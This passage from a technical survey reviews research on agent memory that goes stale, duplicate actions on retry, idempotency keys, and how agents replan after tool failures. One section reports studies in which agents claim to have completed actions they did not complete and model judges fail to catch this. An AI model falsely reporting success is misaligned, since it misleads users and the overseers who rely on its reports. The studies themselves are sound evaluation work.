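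Each scenario has three questions. For the cyclist, one asks directly whether the user still commutes by bike. Another asks for a maintenance plan, assuming the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary request for help planning this week's commute. A judge model, which matched human judgments in 95.8% of cases, classified each answer by whether it took the change into account. The table gives the percentage of answers that did, averaged over both kinds of scenario.

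| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem, a memory system | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem, the team's own system | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

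On ordinary requests, the best model overlooked the change in 37% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 77%. Models often recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it, but accepted it when a question presupposed it. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. Some of the expected conclusions are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has settled in Portland mentions dry heat and a scorpion in their boot, which is supposed to show that they have moved, but they could be on holiday.

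LightMem's failures show why Chao and colleagues want to repair memories at write time. For the first two types of question, LightMem retrieved the new remark in 77.5% of cases. Even when it did, it wrongly answered 56.1% of direct questions and 99.0% of questions with a false assumption. The trouble began when the new remark arrived and LightMem compared it with the three most similar notes. The outdated note was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update. Both versions then stayed in the store, and a direct question about the old fact usually brought up the old note first.

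CUPMem makes the decision when the new remark arrives. It searches for stored facts on the same subject and on subjects that the change might affect, so when a user moves house, it also checks their commute. A model then keeps each fact, marks it as outdated, replaces it or marks its current value as unknown. When a question assumes an outdated fact, CUPMem rejects the assumption, which explains much of its gain. It still failed on more than half of ordinary requests, so correcting the stored facts did not ensure that GPT-4o-mini would apply the change.

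### When the reason for a conclusion fails

CUPMem relies on general knowledge to work out what a change affects, such as the fact that people with broken legs don't cycle. Other connections exist only in a particular set of records. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, study an agent that publishes software and other products after verifying them. Verification can be slow or expensive, so the agent stores the results for later use. One history from their benchmark goes like this:

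1. In session 1, the user pastes a list of components. The library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which depends on the signing key onyx v4. The agent checks all three, and they pass.
2. In session 23, the user mentions a security notice that the key onyx v4 has been revoked. The notice does not name grouse or aspen.
3. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

An item passes only if it is sound and everything it rests on passes:

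grouse passes = grouse is sound **and** aspen is sound **and** onyx is sound

The last condition has failed, so the agent should hold grouse back. But the request mentions only grouse, and the search returns the note that grouse v2 passed verification and nothing about onyx. Every note in the store had been true when the agent wrote it, but with a memory of separate facts, the agent published the library without checking it again.

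The request and the retrieved notes are the same whether onyx is still valid or has been revoked. An agent that has only this information must therefore behave the same way in both cases, as with the two refund histories.

| Decision | Onyx is valid | Onyx has been revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Publish grouse | Correct | Publishes a faulty library |
| Hold grouse back | Withholds a sound library | Correct |
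| Verify grouse again | Correct, but the check was unnecessary | Correct, at the cost of a check |

The agent must therefore either risk a mistake in one world or run the check that its memory was supposed to make unnecessary. This argument applies whenever the retrieved notes omit the failed component and the system returns them exactly as stored. Retrieving more notes helps, but only until the chain gets longer or the store gets fuller.

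Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Luna on simulated histories from software, research and manufacturing. With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that depended on something that had failed. When it decided without a new check and no retrieved note mentioned the failed component, it published 645 of 657 items. When a note did mention the component, it still published 199 of 318, so having the evidence often didn't prevent the mistake. Even when the models that wrote and read the notes both had the whole memory store, the agent published 25% of the items that depended on something that had failed.

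### Links from conclusions to their reasons

The reasons for a conclusion are usually in the same conversation when the agent reaches it, so they are much easier to record then than to find months later. Wang and colleagues' proposed system, Tether, therefore stores a link from each verification result to the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads any results, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If something in the chain has failed, the code presents the results that depend on it as unsettled.

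| Stored result | Rests on | What the agent reads after session 1 | What the agent reads after session 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| onyx v4 | nothing | Passed | Not passing |
| aspen v3 | onyx v4 | Passed | Unsettled |
| grouse v2 | aspen v3 | Passed | Unsettled |

In session 29, the agent finds that grouse is unsettled, verifies it again and holds it back. The notes retrieved for the request still don't mention onyx, but the result for grouse now differs between the two worlds, so the argument no longer applies.

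Of the 1,364 items that depended on a failed component, the agent published 4 with Tether and 844 without the links. With Tether, it made 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 needed to verify everything. Treating every stored result as unsettled after any failure was just as safe for these items but took 32% more checks than Tether. With two existing memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, the agent published about 9% of these items. The rate was that low mainly because the agent verified most items again anyway.

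The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, which have recorded the reasons for beliefs since the 1970s. *PACMI* (2026) also spreads changes along such links and checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact, but it starts from links that are already annotated. Tether has to use a language model to extract them from conversation, and it can miss some. The agent published 9.4% of the affected items when users described the components in a separate session before verification, and 22.1% when they did so afterwards. Almost all of these mistakes involved a missing link. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published 30% even when the descriptions and results arrived together. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should verify everything if even one faulty publication is unacceptable.

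Links between stored facts can also flag too many of them as doubtful. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, built StateMem, a memory system that marks facts for rechecking when something they depend on changes. On their benchmark, removing this feature raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. The links helped with figures that needed recalculating, but in long conversations they also led the model to abandon decisions that were still valid.

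### Deleting outdated facts

Once a system has labelled a fact as outdated, it can leave that fact out of the prompt. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) gives the example of a user who lives in Boston and then moves to Austin. The model answered "Boston" when the prompt included both statements and "Austin" when it included only the current one.

Vinayaka tested how much this depends on correct labels, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. With perfect labels, dropping facts labelled outdated raised accuracy by 18.6 to 23.0 points over giving the model every fact without labels. With about half the labels wrong, dropping them lowered accuracy by about 18 points for all three models. A second run with GPT-4o-mini also tested a method that keeps every fact and shows its label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with unlabelled facts.

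| Labels that are correct | Outdated facts dropped | All facts kept, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 83% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Keeping the facts did not protect the model from bad labels, because a wrong label can lead it to the wrong fact. Dropping a current fact did more harm than keeping an outdated one, because a model can sometimes ignore an extra fact but cannot use a missing one. In a test with Haiku that introduced one type of error at a time, mistakenly keeping outdated facts at a 40% error rate still left a gain of 10.7 points, while mistakenly dropping current facts at the same rate led to a loss of 3.3 points.

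Average label accuracy can therefore be misleading. Simple date-based rules labelled 81% of facts correctly but improved answers by at most 2.6 points. For instance, if a user moved from Boston to Austin and back, the rules treated the second mention of Boston as a duplicate of the first and kept Austin as the current city. Vinayaka recommends deleting facts only after testing the labels on similar questions with known answers, and otherwise keeping every fact and leaving out the labels.

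### Repairs at writing, retrieval and answering

Murshed's benchmark allows a direct comparison of two fixes for outdated notes. One is applied when notes are retrieved, and sorts the most similar notes by date so that the newest comes first. The other is applied when notes are written, and replaces the old note as soon as the system recognises that a new one describes the same fact, which it does here by matching the person's or organisation's full name.

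| Method | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names | Old and new versions both in top five, full names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 11.1% | 97.4% |
| Sorting by date | 92.5% | 73.7% | 97.4% |
| Overwriting | 97.2% | 16.9% | 0% |

Sorting is easy to add to an existing store, but the old version usually stays in the prompt, where it can still mislead the model. Murshed compared two methods that returned the same first result for every question, but only one method had overwritten the old versions. When the prompt showed no dates, overwriting improved two models' answers by 29.5 and 65.6 points.

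Overwriting works only if the system can tell which notes are about the same thing. It failed when a later note called Marcelo Ebrard just "Ebrard". Matching similar names instead of identical ones raised the score from 16.9% to 71.4%. A wrong match can also erase a fact that is still true. Marking the old note as outdated, as CUPMem does, keeps it available if the system has made a mistake.

Outdated memories can be corrected when the model answers, without changing the store. Fan and colleagues tested a wrapper that makes the model write out the history of each relevant value before it answers. The model then applies fixed rules, such as recalculating any figure whose inputs have changed. Added to six memory and retrieval systems, the wrapper raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points on 60 questions from their benchmark. Between 15 and 32 of those points came from the structured history, and the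 rest came from giving the model more context. But the wrapper had access to the original transcript, which may be too long to include after months of use, and its rules target the same kinds of error that were planted in the benchmark.

If the system has stored a link to a memory's source, the agent can also check that source before acting on the memory. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, would use such links. Each agent inherited six memories about a business and could look up the sources of two. One memory was a warning against repeating a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. An agent that looked up that memory's source would have found the newer record.

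The agents looked up the source of the warning only about a fifth of the time. They made the right decision in all 32 of those cases, but followed the outdated warning in 116 of the 150 runs overall. Nakayashiki then automatically used one of the two lookups for the warning, which raised correct decisions from 34 to 145 of 150. A real system would not know in advance which memory is outdated, but the agents did nearly as well when told to prioritise memories that set a limit on an action they were considering. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory had little effect on which ones they looked up.

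The shop could enforce a similar rule with a pre-call check that blocks a shipment to a remembered address until the customer confirms the address in the current session. Ana can say whether Ana's old note is still true, so the check doesn't have to determine that.

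## Actions that may already have happened

In the lamp case, an output filter can withhold the agent's answer, but by then the customer has already received €40 and an email about it. A harness can always restore an agent's context by removing the latest messages, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains, but it can reverse changes to the outside world only where the tools allow it.

To reverse the refund, the shop would have to charge the customer €40, a new action with its own risks. The charge also would not undo anything the customer did in the meantime. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the buyer withdraws it. Agent systems rarely support reversing completed actions. Ding and colleagues' survey found that undoing a completed payment or deletion was rarer than correcting a stored fact.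 The Model Context Protocol has a label for destructive tools, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the protocol's labels do not specify how to reverse an action, at what cost, or for how long that remains possible.

In this example, the shop at least knows that it paid the refund. Sometimes neither the agent nor the harness knows.

### A retry that pays twice

An ordinary retry can refund the lamp twice:

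1. The harness sends the request to refund €40 for order 4417.
2. The payment service sends €40 to the customer.
3. The network loses the confirmation, and the harness reports a timeout.
4. The agent calls issue_refund again with the same arguments.
5. The payment service sends another €40 and returns a confirmation number.
6. The agent tells the customer that €40 is on its way.

Both calls pass a schema check, and the only response that arrives is valid. The monitor that adds up refunds would also miss the problem. It counts only confirmed refunds, so its total is €40 when the customer has received €80. A safer monitor would include the first €40 in its total until the shop knows whether that refund went through.

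Retrying fixed every timeout in the AgentCheck experiment. However, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) points out that such benchmarks do not track whether the failed request had already taken effect.

The alternatives to retrying are also risky. If the agent assumes that the refund worked, the customer may never receive the money. If it charges the customer €40 to cancel the refund, it may be taking money that the shop never refunded. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no strategy built on the tool call alone can rule out all of these errors and still finish the task. The payment service has to offer some way to settle the outcome.

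### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying €40 is not. An idempotency key makes the payment safe to repeat. The harness creates the key, a unique code for this refund, and sends it with every attempt. The payment service stores the key with the outcome. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without paying again.

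*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows why this matters. If a search after the timeout finds no refund, the first request may have failed, it may still be in progress, or the service may have paid but the refund isn't visible yet. The table shows how many refunds the customer eventually receives in each case.

| Next step | First request failed | Still in progress | Paid but not yet visible |
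|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry is therefore justified only if a key guarantees that it cannot cause a second payment, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. An empty search result does not establish either condition.

The key protects the shop from duplicates only if the first attempt included it, the retry repeats it with the same details, and the service still has it on record. In Li's tests of delayed requests, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 retries caused one. The agent invented a new key for two retries, and both caused duplicates.

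Some models can be led to use the wrong key. Liu and colleagues added an invalid key to the prompt alongside the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the valid key. A harness that stores the key and attaches it automatically avoids this problem.

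A harness cannot make an idempotency key work if the tool ignores it. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare that repeating a call is safe, but Trofimov and Novikov note that this label does not supply a key. They examined 98,291 public tools and found that 26% had none of the protocol's behaviour labels.

### Checking before a retry

A wrapper can also check whether an action took effect before repeating it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, designed one for four kinds of failure:

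| Failure | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The payment service pays €40, but its response never arrives |
| Delayed visibility | The service has paid the refund, but a search does not list it yet |
| Partial success | The service creates a refund record without an amount |
| Stale conflict | An employee changes the order after the agent has read it, so the refund fails |

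The wrapper relies on a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action worked. For the lamp refund, it could be "order 4417 has exactly one refund, and its amount is €40". Checking only that a refund record exists would miss a partial success. A developer has to write a postcondition for each action because the wrapper cannot infer it from the call.

The procedure is called verify-before-retry:

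1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a definite failure, the wrapper returns it to the agent.
3. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the system's state to test the postcondition.
4. If the postcondition is true, the wrapper reports success without a retry. If it is false, the wrapper repeats the request with the same key. If the state is inconclusive, the wrapper checks again.
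5. When the wrapper reaches its limit, it reports failure.

The last step can mislead the agent, because the action may have succeeded even though the checks were inconclusive. "Outcome unknown" would be a more accurate message.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulated environment. In one task, the agent activated a customer's account and sent one welcome message, and in the other, it recorded an invoice. The comparison agent was instructed to retry errors without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

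| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, blind retry → wrapper | Successful runs, blind retry → wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% → 0% | 92% → 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% → 16% | 84% → 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% → 20% | 64% → 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% → 16% | 96% → 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% → 20% | 96% → 100% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates at every fault level, although the reductions for the customer task at low and medium levels fell just short of statistical significance. With the wrapper, all high-fault runs of the customer task counted as successful, but a fifth contained duplicates, so a success rate based on the final state can hide repeated actions.

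Most of the benefit seems to come from the check. In a separate test on the customer task, blind retrying led to duplicates in about 42% of runs. The full wrapper reduced this to 28%, and a version that checked but never retried reduced it to 20%. That version also completed slightly more tasks, 80% compared with 72%.

### When the check comes too early

The check can cause duplicates when completed actions are slow to appear in search results. If the payment service has paid the refund but its search index is two minutes behind, the wrapper finds nothing and treats a retry as safe. A request that is still in progress causes the same mistake, even if the index is up to date.

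Li tested these cases with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs on simulated services. In one run, Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn, and the call timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, found no announcement and published it again. The original request then went through, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. The announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed.

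The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when the service had acted at once and only the response was lost, because they usually checked first. The rate rose to 56% when the original request was still in progress, and to 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In the last case, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

Waiting longer before the check helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Suppose a harness always completes a lost request by retrying within T minutes, and new records take λ minutes to become visible. If the original request takes effect more than T + λ minutes after the timeout, every check before the retry gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the harness retries and causes a duplicate. Li proves that any strategy that relies on checking alone can cause duplicates in this way.

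In the experiments, when every delayed request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait led to exactly one action in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. When idempotency keys were available for every action and the harness attached them, 94% of runs had exactly one action, and runs took a minute and a half.

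The earlier experiment measured the gains from verify-before-retry against an agent instructed not to check. When Li added a similar wrapper to current models, Opus 5.5 acted exactly once in 77% of faulted runs with or without it, while a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, improved from 59% to 62%. Automatic retries that the model could not see lowered the average across four models from 72% to 50%.

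GPT-6 Sol became less careful when told that a more elaborate guard would verify the outcome before any repeated request. In runs with delayed requests, it asked a human operator for help 3% of the time, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Agents also caused fewer duplicates when a tool offered no way to check the outcome, because they usually asked the operator, who could find out what had happened.

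### What preventing duplicates leaves unfinished

Suppose the shop's server crashes just after the payment service pays the €40. A key can prevent a second payment, but when the server restarts, the shop still does not know whether the customer has the money, so the agent cannot safely send the confirmation email or close the case.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem by injecting crashes, lost responses and other faults into a system that runs agents' tool calls. The full system records each action in a permanent ledger before sending it and gives each action a key. After a crash, it checks with the target system whether the action took effect, a step called reconciliation. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, using 96 responses that two language models had produced earlier. The table gives the results for one platform, and they were the same on the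 other.

| Outcome | Full system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated action after a crash or repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of three simpler systems |
| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Outcome still unclear after a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

The system without reconciliation still prevented every duplicate in these tests, but it could not determine for any of the 100 actions whether it had happened. A key can help settle this if the harness resends the request and the service returns the original outcome. Xu's system instead reports a repeated request for an unfinished action as ambiguous, so it needs reconciliation to finish the task.

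The target system can also prevent duplicates by accepting a change only from a specified earlier status. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed responses, the simpler systems repeated every alert and ticket update but never a change to a case's status, because only the status change had this check. The shop's payment service could likewise reject a full refund unless the order's status is "paid".

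Recovery slows the system. On Linux, the full system handled about 42 actions per second, compared with 319 for the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved when Xu deliberately made saving that evidence fail. All trials reused 24 constructed cases and a simulated target, so the rates may differ for real services.

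### Agents that report success they did not achieve

An agent may tell the customer that everything worked even when the outcome is unclear or the action failed. In Li's experiment, the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. In 80%, they also listed no action as uncertain.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench for false reports of completed actions. Eight models from 2025 and early 2026 failed 1,730 of these runs. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed to have completed an action that the database had no record of, such as an airline refund of $686. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often justified the claim in its reasoning without checking it.

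Model judges that read the conversations were poor at finding these false claims. Advani measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 50%, and none of the five judges scored above 65%, even when given the full task requirements. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on the words of the closing message scored about 83%. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for review, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were wrong.

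Like the status line that Sethi and colleagues tested, a required report format can make agents more honest about a failed tool. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues gave six models a visible failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test. The models claimed success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be transparent lowered this to 9.3%, and requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action lowered it to 0.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate fell from 34% to 3% with the instruction and to zero with the fields. This benchmark also contained only failures, so the format's effect on reports of real successes is unknown.

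Comparing a report with the agent's own records can also expose false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 real reports. The paper's detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, read each report with the preceding records. Its average F1 score across faithful and unfaithful reports was 93 out of 100. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Newer models with specific instructions can therefore do much better than Advani's judges.

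A log can settle a claim about an action only if it shows whether the action happened. If the agent says it refunded €40 but never called issue_refund, the log is enough to raise an alarm. If the call timed out, the log is the same whether or not the payment service issued the refund, so neither a person nor a model can tell from the log, and someone has to check the payment service.

The shop's output filter could do this before releasing the sentence "€40 is on its way". Ordinary code would request the refunds for order 4417 from the payment service's ledger, including any still in progress, and allow the sentence only if there is exactly one refund of €40. If the service cannot yet return a definite answer, the filter can replace the sentence with "we are checking your refund" and alert an employee.

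## How well agents replan when a tool fails

Suppose check_stock returns −3 units for the broken lamp. A wrapper rejects the count and returns a message that no valid stock figure is available. The shop has avoided a refund based on bad data, but the customer still has a broken lamp. The agent now has to replan, which means changing the remaining steps of a task after one of them has failed.

### What replanning involves

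The agent first has to detect the failure and determine whether it is temporary. If an inventory update is late, a second call to check_stock will return the true count. If the shop has retired the tool, the agent needs another route, such as a tool that lists the contents of each warehouse. If no other route exists, the agent should stop and report that it could not check the stock.

The agent also has to decide how much of the old plan to keep. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* distinguishes local adjustment, which continues from the last step that worked, from global replanning, which discards the plan and starts again. If check_stock fails, the agent should make a local adjustment, because the order record is still good.

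In this example, the wrapper has only detected the failure. It could also retry the stock lookup, but it handles only one tool's responses, so it cannot find a different tool or judge whether the task is still possible. Its message may even be less useful than an ordinary error. Code 410 means that a tool has been permanently removed, while "no valid stock figure" could mean a late update or a broken tool.

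### How ToolMaze measures recovery

ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests the whole process. It has 270 simulated tools modelled on real services: 78 retrieve information, 69 process it and 123 take an action, such as booking a flight. Its 400 tasks use these tools, with 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of explicit permanent faults that each of three tested models recovered from.

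| Level | Routes to the goal | Average calls needed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain of tools, no alternatives | 5.3 | 25.8 | 44.8 | 20.8 |
| C2 | One step has a simple substitute | 5.8 | 61.1 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| C3 | A series of calls can replace another series | 6.7 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 |
| C4 | Several steps have alternatives of either kind | 11.0 | 33.9 | 33.2 | 30.2 |

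Each agent attempts every task without a fault and then with each of four fault types, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. When several tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent cannot avoid it by luck. A transient fault affects only that first call.

Zhu and colleagues had a model write the silent faults, with instructions that common sense or basic logic should be enough to detect each one. Examples include a count of −5 items, a record last updated before it was created, and Tokyo's weather returned for a request about Beijing. The false zero in the lamp case would be much harder to spot.

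Two of ToolMaze's three main measures are the success rate and the recovery rate. The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes. If a permanent fault blocks the only route, the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem. The recovery rate is calculated only from runs in which the agent encountered the fault. It is the share of those runs in which the agent responded properly by retrying, taking another valid route, or stopping when nothing else could work.

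The third measure, recovery cost, shows how many calls the agent wasted. For a successful run, it is

recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed after the fault ÷ calls actually made after the fault)

A failed run has a cost of 1. Suppose check_stock returns error 503 but would work on the next try. The agent then needs three more calls, to check_stock, issue_refund and send_email. If it makes only those three, the cost is 0. If it first looks up the order three more times, it makes six calls, and the cost is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

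The average cost can be misleading because runs that never reach the fault count as 0. On silent permanent faults with a standard prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a lower average cost than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (68% vs. 92%) because many of its runs never reached the faulty tool. It still completed fewer tasks (4.5% vs. 6.0%).

### Recovery from the four fault types

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six models with downloadable weights. The next table, like the previous one, gives recovery rates when the prompt included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for how to respond.

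| Model | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 81.4% | 38.1% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 53.1% | 55.0% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 38.9% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.4% | 47.9% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57.7% | 27.8% | 9.9% | 12.1% |

Recovery was on average 37 percentage points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones. The gap was 54 points for transient faults and 21 points for permanent ones, but recovery from permanent faults had much less room to fall because it was only 38.1% even when the faults were explicit. The relative drops were closer, at about two thirds for transient faults and just over half for permanent ones.

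These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much better detection could help. If a wrapper replaced every silent fault with a clear error, and agents then recovered as often as they do from explicit faults, their recovery rate would rise from 27.7% to 81.4% for transient faults, but only from 17.6% to 38.1% for permanent ones. Agents would still fail to recover from most permanent faults. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the wrapper never rejects a good result and that its messages are as informative as ToolMaze's error codes.

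Agents did best at level C2, where one simple substitute exists. At C1, the only correct response to a permanent fault is to stop, but many agents carried on. In one example from the paper, the agent recognised that a date-conversion tool was returning corrupted data but still called the next tool in the chain. When the permanent fault at C1 was explicit, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 60% of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 21%.

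At C3, the agent may have to abandon a whole series of calls and begin another. C4 adds more branches and raises the average number of calls from 6.7 to 11.0, so an agent that recovers well still has more chances to make a mistake.

A substitute tool seems to help even when a retry would be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 8% of silent transient faults at C1 and 52% at C2. But the faults affected different tools at the two levels, so the substitute may not explain the whole difference.

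### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues also compared recovery with model size, using the six models with downloadable weights. In their fit, a tenfold increase in parameters went with 17.85 points more success without faults, but only 4.88 points more recovery. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that may need its own training.

Six models are too few to support a precise ratio, especially since three are from the Qwen family. Without faults, those three had almost the same success rate at 27 billion parameters (42.3%), 35 billion (41.5%) and 397 billion (42.0%). The upward trend therefore depends heavily on MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which differ from the Qwen models in training as well as size. Recovery was also flat within the Qwen family, where the smallest and largest models both averaged 35.3% across the four fault types with the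 warning in the prompt.

The data do support a weaker claim that skill at ordinary tasks is a poor guide to recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate when there were no faults, at 77.0%, compared with 71.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini recovered from silent transient faults almost twice as often.

Comparing models within one family tests the effect of size more fairly than comparing across families. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5 on questions where a function the agent needs suddenly becomes unavailable. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but models of every size lost accuracy when the function failed.

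### Finding another route

*Hell or High Water* is a benchmark of 830 questions that require information from databases. The agent uses a search tool to find functions among the 4,450 available. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. One uses a single function, and another combines several. When the agent tries its first solution, the software disables the function and returns a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

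This is about as clear as a failure can be, but accuracy still fell sharply:

| Model | No failure | First route disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Search was a larger problem than vague questions when agents had to replan after a tool failure. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the prompt instead listed only the three functions relevant to the question, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy after a failure. With 81 functions in the prompt, its accuracy after a failure fell below 40%. Wang and colleagues also added details to the questions to remove ambiguity, but Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 still lost about a third of their accuracy after a failure.

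These models date from 2024, but newer ones have similar trouble. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks with a library of 1,665 tools. The agent can search for tools that use the information it has or produce the information it needs. Every task takes at least five different tool calls.

In the harder version of the benchmark, the software blocks some of the tools that the agent needs and offers replacements. If the agent looks for a tool that returns the status of a refund, it may get one of three substitutes:

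- a tool that returns an explicit error
- a tool that returns a silent error, such as a refund status of "tuna"
- a working tool for something else, such as the status of the order

When some routes to the answer are blocked, at least one always remains. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score without blocking, at 77.1%.

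The working but unsuitable tools did little harm, because the agents rarely called them. Silent errors did the most harm. In a closer look at four models, agents passed the false value to a later tool in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. They never passed on an explicit error message, but they sometimes kept searching for tools that needed the missing value, as if the failed call had supplied it.

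Poor search explains less of the failure here than in the older benchmark. In failed runs, Liu and colleagues examined the calls that brought the agent no closer to an answer. For 71.1% of these calls with blocking, and 78.0% without it, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. It tended to choose from its latest search results, even when a more useful tool had appeared earlier.

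Giving agents more chances did not help much either. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the team told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models improved by less than 5 points, even though they could infer from the instruction that their answer was wrong.

### When the substitute is in plain view

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the search problem. In 300 of its test cases, the model reads a partly completed run in which an important tool has just returned a faulty result. Another tool on the model's list can do the same job, and the model only has to choose the next action. The paper sorts these choices into five behaviours, and the table gives the percentages for five of the 12 models.

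| Model | Uses the substitute | Uses a different tool | Retries the broken tool | Refuses | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
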